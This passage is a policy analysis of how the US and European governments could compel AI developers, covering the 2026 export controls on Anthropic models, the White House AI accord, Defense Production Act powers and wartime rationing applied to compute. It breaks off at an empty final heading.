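The lawyers accepted that the risk had a factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities. Their objection about remote access seems the strongest because companies across the industry had relied on the department's published opinions.

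No court ruled on these points in June. Anthropic did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion, a legal technology company whose staff in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, asked a court to set the letter aside, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

Access came back in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5. Anthropic said that the government had approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the department lifted the controls on both models and Anthropic began to restore access worldwide. The company had meanwhile changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on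 users' citizenship, presumably to be able to exclude foreigners if it had to.

Ayres and Braithwaite's regulator would have escalated more slowly. Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but the department still went from persuasion to something close to a suspended licence, with no warning or fine in between. The reported danger may have justified the speed. The department then quickly relaxed the controls as Anthropic cooperated, which fits the pyramid better.

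HSF Kramer inferred that companies may do better to negotiate than to sue. One case is weak evidence for this, because nobody knows how long the controls would have lasted if Anthropic had gone to court. Other developers could also draw the less reassuring lesson that an early preview had not protected Anthropic from compulsion. Anthropic was already in litigation with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, which made it even harder for those developers to judge their own risk.

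### OpenAI's limited release and Ball's objection

The administration asked, but did not order, OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company announced that it would start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a "short-term step" and the best route to wider availability in the following weeks.

The threat model would predict this answer. Two weeks earlier, the department had shown that it could cut off an AI model's foreign users in 90 minutes, so compulsion must have looked both more likely and more damaging than on 2 June. The threat also applied to OpenAI individually, so it could not free-ride on other companies. But OpenAI may have had its own worries about the AI model. Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April, before the order existed, and threats alone do not explain that decision.

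Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, argued that the voluntary scheme had become a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarises his essay and notes that he was about to join OpenAI, though he said the views were his own. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. He accepted that the risks were real, but wrote that developers earn back the cost of training a model in its first few months on the market, and that investors were not building $100 billion data centres to serve 100 approved companies. He expected the approach to "break the AI industry within three to six months".

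The administration maintained that the review was voluntary and balanced American leadership in AI against growing concern about cybersecurity. The order's text supports the claim that the review was voluntary, since a developer that declines one breaks no law. Ball's description is still a fair account of late June, when two leading developers were each limiting a new model to users known to the government and officials had published no standards for the review. It fits less well after 30 June, when the department lifted its controls on Anthropic. That reversal also means that his forecast about the industry was never properly tested.

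Ball wanted the government to certify private auditors, who would check whether each laboratory followed its own published safety plan. Part of that idea reappeared three months later, but without government certification.

### The White House accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of controls, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for them, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported:

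| Layer | What the company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, in training and in use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
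| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

A company that breaks these promises faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but it names no agency to supervise compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also does not set qualifications for auditors, define what they must test or require companies to publish the results. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and if the auditor finds a serious problem, the accord does not specify what the board committee must do.

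The federal threat behind the accord is also weak. The administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation, and the accord suggests only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law. Under the threat model, companies in these conditions should accept only commitments that require little of them. The accord fits that prediction fairly well, because many developers already had internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes.

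Companies face stronger pressure from outside the accord. Crowell & Moring mention a new Illinois law that requires safety audits, California laws on validating auditors, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that contains many of the accord's principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and is expected to compel testimony and documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Although the accord has no legal force, the FTC might have a case against a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned.

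Mandatory rules have quickly followed voluntary commitments before. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, then issued an order with mandatory reporting requirements that October. The accord also creates a legal risk for its signatories, who agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

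The administration's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The deadlines set on 3 December were the first real progress on the accord itself. According to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. The deadlines make a failure easier to notice but add no penalty for it, and the earliest was still four weeks away.

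### The same threats applied to chips and staff

None of these measures required a company to report its chips, give up computing capacity or retain a researcher. However, is-informed letters can cover chips, and the Commerce Department sent them to Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China. Restricting chips also avoids the argument over whether a model counts as technology. A threat to restrict chip exports should therefore be more credible than a threat to restrict a model.

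Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all of their accelerators, so either might keep every promise and still lose capacity if its cloud company refused a request. However, five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and free-riding is easier to spot among five companies than in a large industry.

The Anthropic letter affected staff more directly. For two weeks, foreign employees needed a licence to use models that some of them had presumably helped to build. The letter put the legal duty on their employer, though. A threat against individual researchers would work differently because they can leave. Suppose an order to stay in a post would cost a researcher $1 million in lost pay, but moving abroad would cost only $200,000. If the researcher could still move after the order, a 30% chance of it would have an expected cost of $60,000, not $300,000.

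The accord may make the shortage of specialists slightly worse, because its signatories need auditors who understand frontier models. Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's chief executive, guessed that the United States has about 500 top-tier AI researchers and doubted that any would leave a laboratory to work for the government. He also asked who would choose auditing laboratories over working in them. If Altman's much higher guess at the number of capable people is closer to the truth, the companies should have less trouble finding auditors by the end of December.

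## Legal tests that open compulsory powers

A threat is more credible if the government already has the legal power to carry it out. Laws that grant compulsory powers usually set a test, such as a declared emergency or a finding that a material is scarce, and some tests are much harder to meet than others. An American president can move a defence order to the front of a supplier's queue simply by judging that national defence calls for it. The European Commission cannot do the same at a chip plant until the member states' governments have voted that there is a crisis.

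### Two powers in the Defense Production Act

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), reproduced by FindLaw, contains the act's main compulsory powers. The president can require companies to prioritize contracts that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" over all others. He can also require a company to accept such a contract if he finds the company capable of the work, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks appropriate.

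Putting government orders first is the well-tested power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that the government regularly uses it for defence procurement, including software and IT services. The supplier still sells its usual products but delivers them to the government sooner. Compelled contracts and allocation interfere more, because a company may have to take on work it would have refused, or let officials decide who gets its output. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but has otherwise rarely used it.

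The president can use either power if he judges that it serves national defence. He does not have to declare an emergency or prove a shortage. The Act's definition of national defence also covers energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the administration was using DPA money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that it was also using the money for oil refining, to lower fuel prices. These were subsidies rather than orders, but they rely on the same definition of national defence.

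Where the DPA does require a formal finding, one sentence may be enough. In June 2026 Trump opened the way for voluntary agreements among weapons makers with a memo stating that conditions existed "which may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

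A company that wilfully refuses a valid order commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Rozenshtein therefore expects an objecting company to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. The judge could decide whether the order exceeded the statute, but would have little basis for deciding whether national defence needed it.

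### The extra findings for the civilian market

The president must find more than this before he uses section 101 to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The official text on govinfo requires two findings:

1. The material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence.
2. Defence needs for it cannot otherwise be met without dislocating its normal civilian distribution so significantly as to create "appreciable hardship".

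The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of section 101, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market.

To see how the second finding works, suppose American buyers purchase 5 million accelerators a year. If the Pentagon needed 50,000, priority orders would use up less than four days' supply, and the president could hardly claim that other buyers faced hardship. If it needed 2 million, priority orders would take almost five months' supply, and other customers of the companies that received those orders might get nothing. The president could then argue that a general allocation would spread the loss more evenly.

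The two findings apply to "any material", whereas the allocation power also covers services and facilities. A chip is clearly a material, but rented computing time is more naturally a service. Read literally, the law would let the president allocate cloud capacity across the civilian market without making either finding. That would matter a great deal to developers that rent their chips, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A court might be reluctant to conclude that Congress protected companies that buy chips but not those that rent them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

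Presidents have used this power for purposes unrelated to war. In a memorandum reproduced on govinfo, President Biden let the health secretary control the civilian distribution of infant formula ingredients during the 2022 shortage.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would tighten the test by letting the president use section 101 only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also limit control of the civilian market to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days. The Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, and an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed adding the same time limit to the annual defence bill. The time limit could matter in a long chip shortage. The emergency requirement would constrain presidents less, because they declare national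 emergencies themselves.

### When the Act expires

The DPA was in force at the start of December 2026, but most of it was due to expire on the 11th. Congress has set an end date since 1950 and has repeatedly moved it. The most recent extension, part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the date from 30 September to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

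Government funding runs out on the same day. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards a package of stopgap funding and defence policy, but the parties had not agreed on its terms (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). That package could also carry another short extension of the DPA.

The Act's authority lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not restore it until that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). During the gap, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts or add a rating to an existing one. Haynes Boone's *defense production act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders* explains that they could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carried a rating.

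A few sections of the DPA never expire, including those on voluntary agreements and on reviews of foreign takeovers. Section 705, which officials used to demand reports from AI developers, does expire. If it and the other expiring sections lapsed, the government could still negotiate with chip companies but could not use the DPA to make them answer questions or fill new orders.

### What the Pentagon could demand from Anthropic

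In February 2026 the Pentagon came close to testing the limits of section 101 of the Defense Production Act (DPA). Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new terms and threatened to invoke the DPA if it refused.

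Rozenshtein argues that the legal answer depends on what exactly the government demands:

| Demand | Fit with the DPA |
|---|---|
| The same service other customers get, but sooner | Well established |
| Claude without the contractual restrictions | Contested; the broad allocation wording somewhat favours the government |
| Claude retrained to remove its built-in restrictions | Hardest to defend, because it looks like a new product |

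The main question is whether the government can demand a product that the company does not make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have claimed that it can. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, disagrees. Baker, whose study of the DPA is one of Rozenshtein's sources, argues that if Congress meant to grant this power, it should have written it into the law. The Commerce Department's own regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

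The government could argue that Claude without the contractual restrictions would be the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude, so the government would be asking for a new service. The government would find it harder to justify forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude, though it could point to the Act's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology. A court would also have to consider whether forced retraining violates Anthropic's freedom of speech, and courts have not settled whether training a model counts as expression.

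By the same reasoning, orders for compute are easier to defend when the capacity already exists. A cloud company that rents out H100s would struggle to argue that delivering them earlier means supplying a new product. It would have a stronger case against an order to design a secure military data centre if it had never built one.

### The courts and the supply-chain label

Anthropic refused the terms, and the Pentagon excluded it instead of compelling it. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The department ordered Claude removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their defence work. As Rozenshtein had observed, this was hard to reconcile with the threatened DPA order, which implied that the military could not do without Claude.

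The department relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the first statute, which requires a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

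On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted building restrictions into Claude's design through training as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

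The two courts reached opposite results on largely the same facts, mostly because of a few words of statutory definition. The second statute required Hegseth to conclude that removal was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The majority accepted his conclusions as reasonable. Requiring demanding findings may therefore give a company little protection if judges defer to the official who makes them.

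Neither court interpreted the DPA, but the majority's reasoning could help Anthropic if the government ordered it to retrain Claude. If the restrictions are part of the model's design, a model without them looks more like a new product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors against ordinary contractors (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak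 evidence for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision by then.

### The EU's crisis stage

The EU Chips Act of 2023 separates monitoring for shortages from responding to them. Under Articles 19 to 22, the European Commission maps the semiconductor industry, monitors warning signs with the member states and consults them if it expects a shortage. At this stage, it relies largely on information that companies provide voluntarily.

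Under Article 23, the crisis stage requires serious disruptions that have caused significant shortages. Those shortages must prevent critical sectors from getting, repairing or maintaining essential products, to a degree that would seriously harm those sectors. The Commission assesses the evidence, consults a board of national representatives and proposes activation. The Council, where the member states' governments vote, can then activate the crisis stage by qualified majority for up to 12 months, and can extend it.

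Activation gives the Commission two compulsory powers. Article 25 lets it demand information from companies about their production capacity and the disruption. Article 26 lets it issue priority-rated orders, but only to plants that have a special status under the Act or that accepted the possibility of such orders in return for public money. A company that ignores an order risks a penalty of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day, which is up to €150,000 a day for a company with annual sales of €3.65 billion.

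The test would be hard to meet for frontier AI. Digital infrastructure is one of the Act's critical sectors, so a shortage that stopped data centres from running might count, but a developer's wish for a bigger cluster would not. Priority orders would also be of little use, because TSMC makes the leading accelerators in Taiwan and designed its Dresden plant for older chip types. These articles are from the 2023 Act, and the Commission began consulting on a successor, often called Chips Act 2.0, in September 2025.

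### The Dutch order to Nexperia

The Netherlands had a much faster instrument, the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which lets a minister intervene in a company to keep goods available for an emergency before one happens. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used it on Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. For up to a year he could block or reverse company decisions, including transfers of assets and technology out of the country. He cited serious governance failures and a danger that Europe would lose essential know-how, but published little evidence at first.

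The Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam soon acted as well, under a different test. At the request of Nexperia's managers, it suspended the company's Chinese chief executive in early October and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. The court had to find well-founded reasons to doubt that Nexperia was being run properly, and it gave Wingtech a hearing.

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers, and it packaged about 70% of its European output in China. On 4 October China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and within weeks car factories were running short of chips. The order was meant to keep chips available, but it had helped cause the shortage. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after 50 days, citing constructive talks with China. The suspension did not affect the court's measures, and in February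 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of the company.

The EU did not activate its crisis stage during the Nexperia shortage. The procedure may have been too slow to help, but using it would also have given other governments time to consider how China might respond.

### US emergency economic powers

To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Biden used the Act in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. Because the Act requires a foreign interest, it is useful for keeping compute or money from a rival, but not for making an American cloud company serve an American laboratory first.

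Courts rarely question whether an emergency exists, but they do decide what declaring one allows the government to do. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize them. Rozenshtein expects courts to be similarly sceptical of ambitious readings of the Defense Production Act, although he accepts that Congress clearly meant that act to permit some compulsion.

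An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end one sooner, but the president can veto its resolution, so in practice opponents need a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### The four laws compared

| | DPA, section 101 | EU Chips Act | Dutch Act of 1952 | IEEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate | Probably weeks, because the Council must vote | Immediate | Immediate |
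| Evidence | President's judgement; two findings for the civilian market | Shortages that seriously harm critical sectors | Minister's judgement of a risk to supply | Declaration of a foreign threat |
| Court review | Mainly whether the order exceeds the statute | EU courts | Dutch administrative courts | Scope of the powers, rarely the emergency itself |
| Compensation | Supplier receives its usual price | Supplier receives a fair price | Unsettled for Nexperia's owner | Usually none, though owners keep title to frozen assets |
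| Expiry | Act due to lapse on 11 December 2026 | Up to 12 months, renewable | Up to a year for the Nexperia order | One year, renewable |

The three laws that allow immediate action also require the least evidence beforehand, so an affected company usually has to challenge the action after the damage has begun.

Compensation goes to the supplier, not to the customers whose orders are displaced. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate cheaply when the government took the mill's whole output for the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. The DPA also shields suppliers from damages claims when they break a contract to obey a valid order. An AI developer that lost rented chips to a government order might therefore be unable to recover its losses from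 either the government or the supplier.

### Whether emergency powers outlast emergencies

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows like a ratchet, expanding during a war or depression and then shrinking, but not to the size it would have been without the crisis. Officials and favoured industries defend the new powers, and the public gets used to them.

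The DPA fits this account well. Congress passed it for the Korean War, and it still exists more than 70 years later. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the law "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Emergency declarations have lasted too. Presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. When the main export control law lapsed in 2001, George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep chip and other export licences going. The system depended on that emergency until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

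But many powers have ended. The original DPA also let the government requisition property and control wages and prices, and Congress let those powers lapse by 1953. The War Production Board, which allocated American metals during the Second World War, closed within three months of Japan's surrender. Because people forget the laws that lapsed, they exaggerate the ratchet. Higgs's critics can also point to Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in Europe, so crises cannot be the only cause of government growth.

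Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates the legal authority from the orders made under it. Orders often end quickly when they are burdensome: the Dutch one lasted 50 days, and the export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18. The authority lasts much longer, because an unused law imposes almost no burden. The Goods Availability Act was 73 years old when Karremans used it, apparently for the first time. An expiry date helps only if legislators use it to reconsider the law. The DPA's lapse in 2025 coincided with a government shutdown, and Congress soon restored the Act without deciding whether the country still needed it.

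## Priority orders and allocation of compute

As long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act (DPA) in force, an American president can ration an input through priority orders or allocations. Priority orders rank claims without limiting their total, so officials can issue more of them than suppliers can fill. To make allocations, the government measures the supply and divides it, so the shares should not add up to more than the supply. Priority orders are much easier to issue, because an official only has to know that one order matters more than another. To allocate an input sensibly, the official has to know how much of it exists and what each user would do with a share.

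### How a priority order works

Most American priority orders follow Commerce Department rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016). Suppose the Pentagon wants 1,000 servers from an American manufacturer that has already sold its next three months' output. The order goes through five steps:

1. **Rating.** The Pentagon puts a priority rating, a delivery date and a signature on the order, with a statement that the supplier is "required to follow all the provisions" of the system, in the wording reproduced by CustomsMobile. The rating combines a priority level with a code for the programme. In DX-A2, an example from the Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024), DX is the level and A2 stands for missiles.
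2. **Acceptance.** The manufacturer must accept if it normally sells such servers and the Pentagon meets its usual price and terms. It has 10 or 15 working days to answer, depending on the rating, though an emergency order can set a shorter limit. Promises to unrated customers are no excuse for refusing. If earlier rated orders make the delivery date impossible, the manufacturer must offer the earliest date it can meet.
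3. **Scheduling.** The manufacturer rearranges production only as far as it needs to. If it could deliver on time anyway, its other customers would notice nothing.
4. **Extension.** It places orders with the same rating for the circuit boards, power units and accelerators it needs, and its suppliers do the same with theirs.
5. **Displacement.** Unrated customers all along this chain wait longer.

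The obligation to prioritize a rated order passes down the supply chain only within the United States. A rated order can move the Pentagon to the front of Nvidia's queue, but TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, has no duty under American law to give Nvidia more of its output.

Priority orders carry one of two ratings. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an internal order approved on 5 August, defines DX as the rating for programmes "of the highest national priority" and DO as the rating for all other authorised programmes. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated ones. Suppliers rank orders with the same rating by delivery date.

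The Energy Department's order restricts allocation more tightly than the routine use of priority ratings. Contractors who run the department's laboratories can place rated orders once officials authorise them. But a request to control the distribution of a material or service in the domestic market is "an extraordinary request" that must involve the department's senior leaders. The order covers electricity and fuel as well as industrial goods, so it matters to data-centre builders.

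It also includes some safeguards against the overuse of ratings. Officials must check, where feasible, whether a new rating would conflict with another federal programme, and the department's nuclear weapons agency must report each year how much it bought under each rating. Commerce's rules forbid buyers from using a rating to get more than they need, or to get it sooner than they need it. However, if several programmes pay for one component that cannot be divided, the whole component takes the highest rating among them. This is sensible for a single component, but it also allows high ratings to spread. An executive order of March 2026 added another risk by letting the energy and commerce secretaries use some of the president's DPA powers independently of each other.

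### When rated orders exceed supply

If a supplier has 100 units of capacity and rated orders total 30, it fills them all and has 70 left for other customers. If rated orders total 120, unrated customers get nothing and 20 units of rated orders go unfilled. The rating then no longer helps the supplier choose which orders to fill, because they are all rated.

Officials can then create a higher rating for the most urgent 40 units. The supplier fills those orders first, and the buyers who ordered the other 80 units compete for the remaining 60. These buyers now have a strong reason to request the higher rating too. Once it covers 110 units, more than the 100 the supplier can deliver, it also stops working.

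| Rated orders | Higher rating | Lower rating | Left for unrated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, all with one rating | None issued | 30 of 30 filled | 70 |
| 120, all with one rating | None issued | 100 of 120 filled | 0 |
| 120, with 40 upgraded | 40 of 40 filled | 60 of 80 filled | 0 |
| 120, with 110 upgraded | 100 of 110 filled | 0 of 10 filled | 0 |

The American system of priority ratings for war production began in 1940 with the ratings A, B and C, each with ten subdivisions, according to *Defensive War*, part of an official history of the war programme. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) explains that officials tended to give A-1 to every contract that crossed their desks, because nobody could then blame them for a late delivery. Contractors could rate their own subcontracts and did the same. In November 1941, officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a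 to A-1-j, and they later added AA and AAA.

The volume of orders would have strained any system. In the first half of 1942 the government placed more than $100 billion of war contracts, more than the American economy had ever produced in a year. A priority rating did not expire and did not depend on how much material was available, so people called it a "hunting license". By June, manufacturers were sending Washington up to 130,000 priority applications a week.

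Some of the results were absurd. Locomotive plants switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history, reports that some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while builders of escort ships to fight German submarines urgently needed steel.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

In mid-1942 the War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of the war economy, tried to replace priority ratings by telling each plant how much metal it could buy. The board could then match each plant's materials, so that a plant short of copper would not receive steel it could not use. But thousands of manufacturers had to report every order and stock of metal to Washington. Critics pointed out that if the board lost a form, a plant that made an essential bombsight part might have to close.

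Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the board, produced a simpler system, the Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced in November 1942. It covered only steel, copper and aluminium, because Eberstadt expected the rest of the war economy to adjust to the supply of those three metals. It worked as follows:

1. Seven claimant agencies, including the War Department, the Navy and an office for civilian supplies, told the board how much of each metal they needed.
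2. The board compared the requests with its estimate of supply, and its Requirements Committee cut them and gave each agency an allotment.
3. Each agency reduced its programmes to fit and divided its allotment among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed shares on to their subcontractors. Each share had a number that served as a ration ticket for a particular programme and month.
5. The tickets reached the mills with the orders for metal. The mills filled the orders and reported their shipments to the board.

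Companies that sold ordinary components to many buyers received allotments directly from the board. Cheating carried a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both, the same as for refusing a valid DPA order today.

The figures for the last quarter of 1943, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff took from the board's reports, show how large the cuts were:

| Material | Agencies requested | Estimated supply | Board allotted | Agencies passed on |
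|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

Agencies' requests for steel exceeded supply by 27%, and the board's allotments reduced the excess to 9%. The board still allotted more steel than it expected the mills to produce, possibly to keep them working at full capacity, so even an allocation may not divide the supply exactly.

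The plan did not ration components, and many ships and aircraft were waiting for valves, motors or bearings even though there was plenty of steel. A manufacturer with too many top-rated orders for parts had to fill the earliest first, so the Navy might receive electrical equipment for a ship that was a year from launch while the Army waited for something urgent. From February 1943 the board also controlled delivery schedules for the scarcest components. That September it required contractors on certain programmes to trace each part to the finished product it was for, but five months later it dropped the most elaborate version of this system because of the paperwork.

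### Whether the plan deserves its reputation

Many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with rescuing American war production. The most influential, Eliot Janeway, pointed out that munitions output rose from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff object that annual figures don't show when output rose within the year. The plan began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak.

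They also tested monthly output for changes in trend. For most kinds of munitions, growth sped up in January 1942, just after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Growth in ammunition output sped up again in February 1943, before the plan was operating. In a separate test that controlled for the number of unemployed workers, they found no statistically significant effect of the plan on output. The estimates were positive for everything except aircraft, but imprecise.

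The metals were no longer very scarce. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel the following March, and each then fell because orders fell. Agencies also left some of their allotments unused, which suggests that not all of them were valuable.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff prefer to compare the mobilisation to a gold rush. The government offered high prices and took on much of the risk, and companies and workers rushed to take advantage. Critics had accused the aluminium producer Alcoa of expanding too slowly before the war, but it built new plants once government contracts offered good profits at little risk. Its production tripled between 1941 and 1943. They also see the plan as a retreat from central planning, because it controlled fewer materials than its predecessor and left most decisions to the agencies and their contractors.

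The timing makes it very unlikely that the ration tickets caused the boom. The evidence against crediting the board's wider effort to bring military demands down to what industry could produce is weaker. The Army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion that February to $31 billion in November, about what industry delivered. The board won that reduction before any mill had received a ration ticket, and *Full Tide of War* argues that all the other controls would have been futile without such cuts. A government that allocates compute would probably also gain more from cutting its requests to a realistic total than from an elaborate system for passing shares down the supply chain.

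### What the government could ration

The DPA covers materials, services and facilities, so the government could issue priority orders for at least three things that AI developers need:

- **Chips and servers.** A rated order would bring new hardware to a chosen buyer sooner, but could do little about the foreign plants that limit total supply.
- **Cloud hours.** An order for computing time would draw on chips that are already running, most of which belong to a few American companies.
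- **Power equipment.** Transformers and circuit breakers are in short supply, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play*. In April 2026 Trump issued findings that let the Energy Department use DPA money to expand their production, though the federation doubted that there was enough money to carry them out. A rated order would work faster, but a transformer that went to a data centre might come from the order of an electric utility.

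The government could also allocate compute. The Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) sets out procedures for this, which provide for three kinds of order. A set-aside could require a cloud company to reserve a fifth of its capacity for future rated orders. A directive could require it to start or stop a particular service. An allotment could limit a developer to a fixed number of chip-hours a month.

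Cloud computing time is much easier to reassign than steel. Steel plate rolled for a ship is of little use for an aircraft engine, and it takes weeks to move by train. A cloud company can save a tenant's work, clear the machines and give another user access within hours or days. It can also reverse the decision later, with no loss except computing time.

Compute is also easier to divide than most wartime goods. A ship cannot sail without its valves, but a developer with fewer chips can usually still train its model, though more slowly. If officials cut a 60-day training run from 60,000 chips to 50,000, it would take about 72 days, assuming the smaller cluster had enough memory and ran as efficiently.

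Nobody can store computing time. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943) explained that allocations should deliver materials at the right time "and not before". Steel that arrives early ties up supply but can be stored until it is needed, whereas computing time that arrives before researchers are ready is lost. Officials would therefore have to adjust compute allocations far more often than the wartime plan's three-month cycle.

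### What would go wrong

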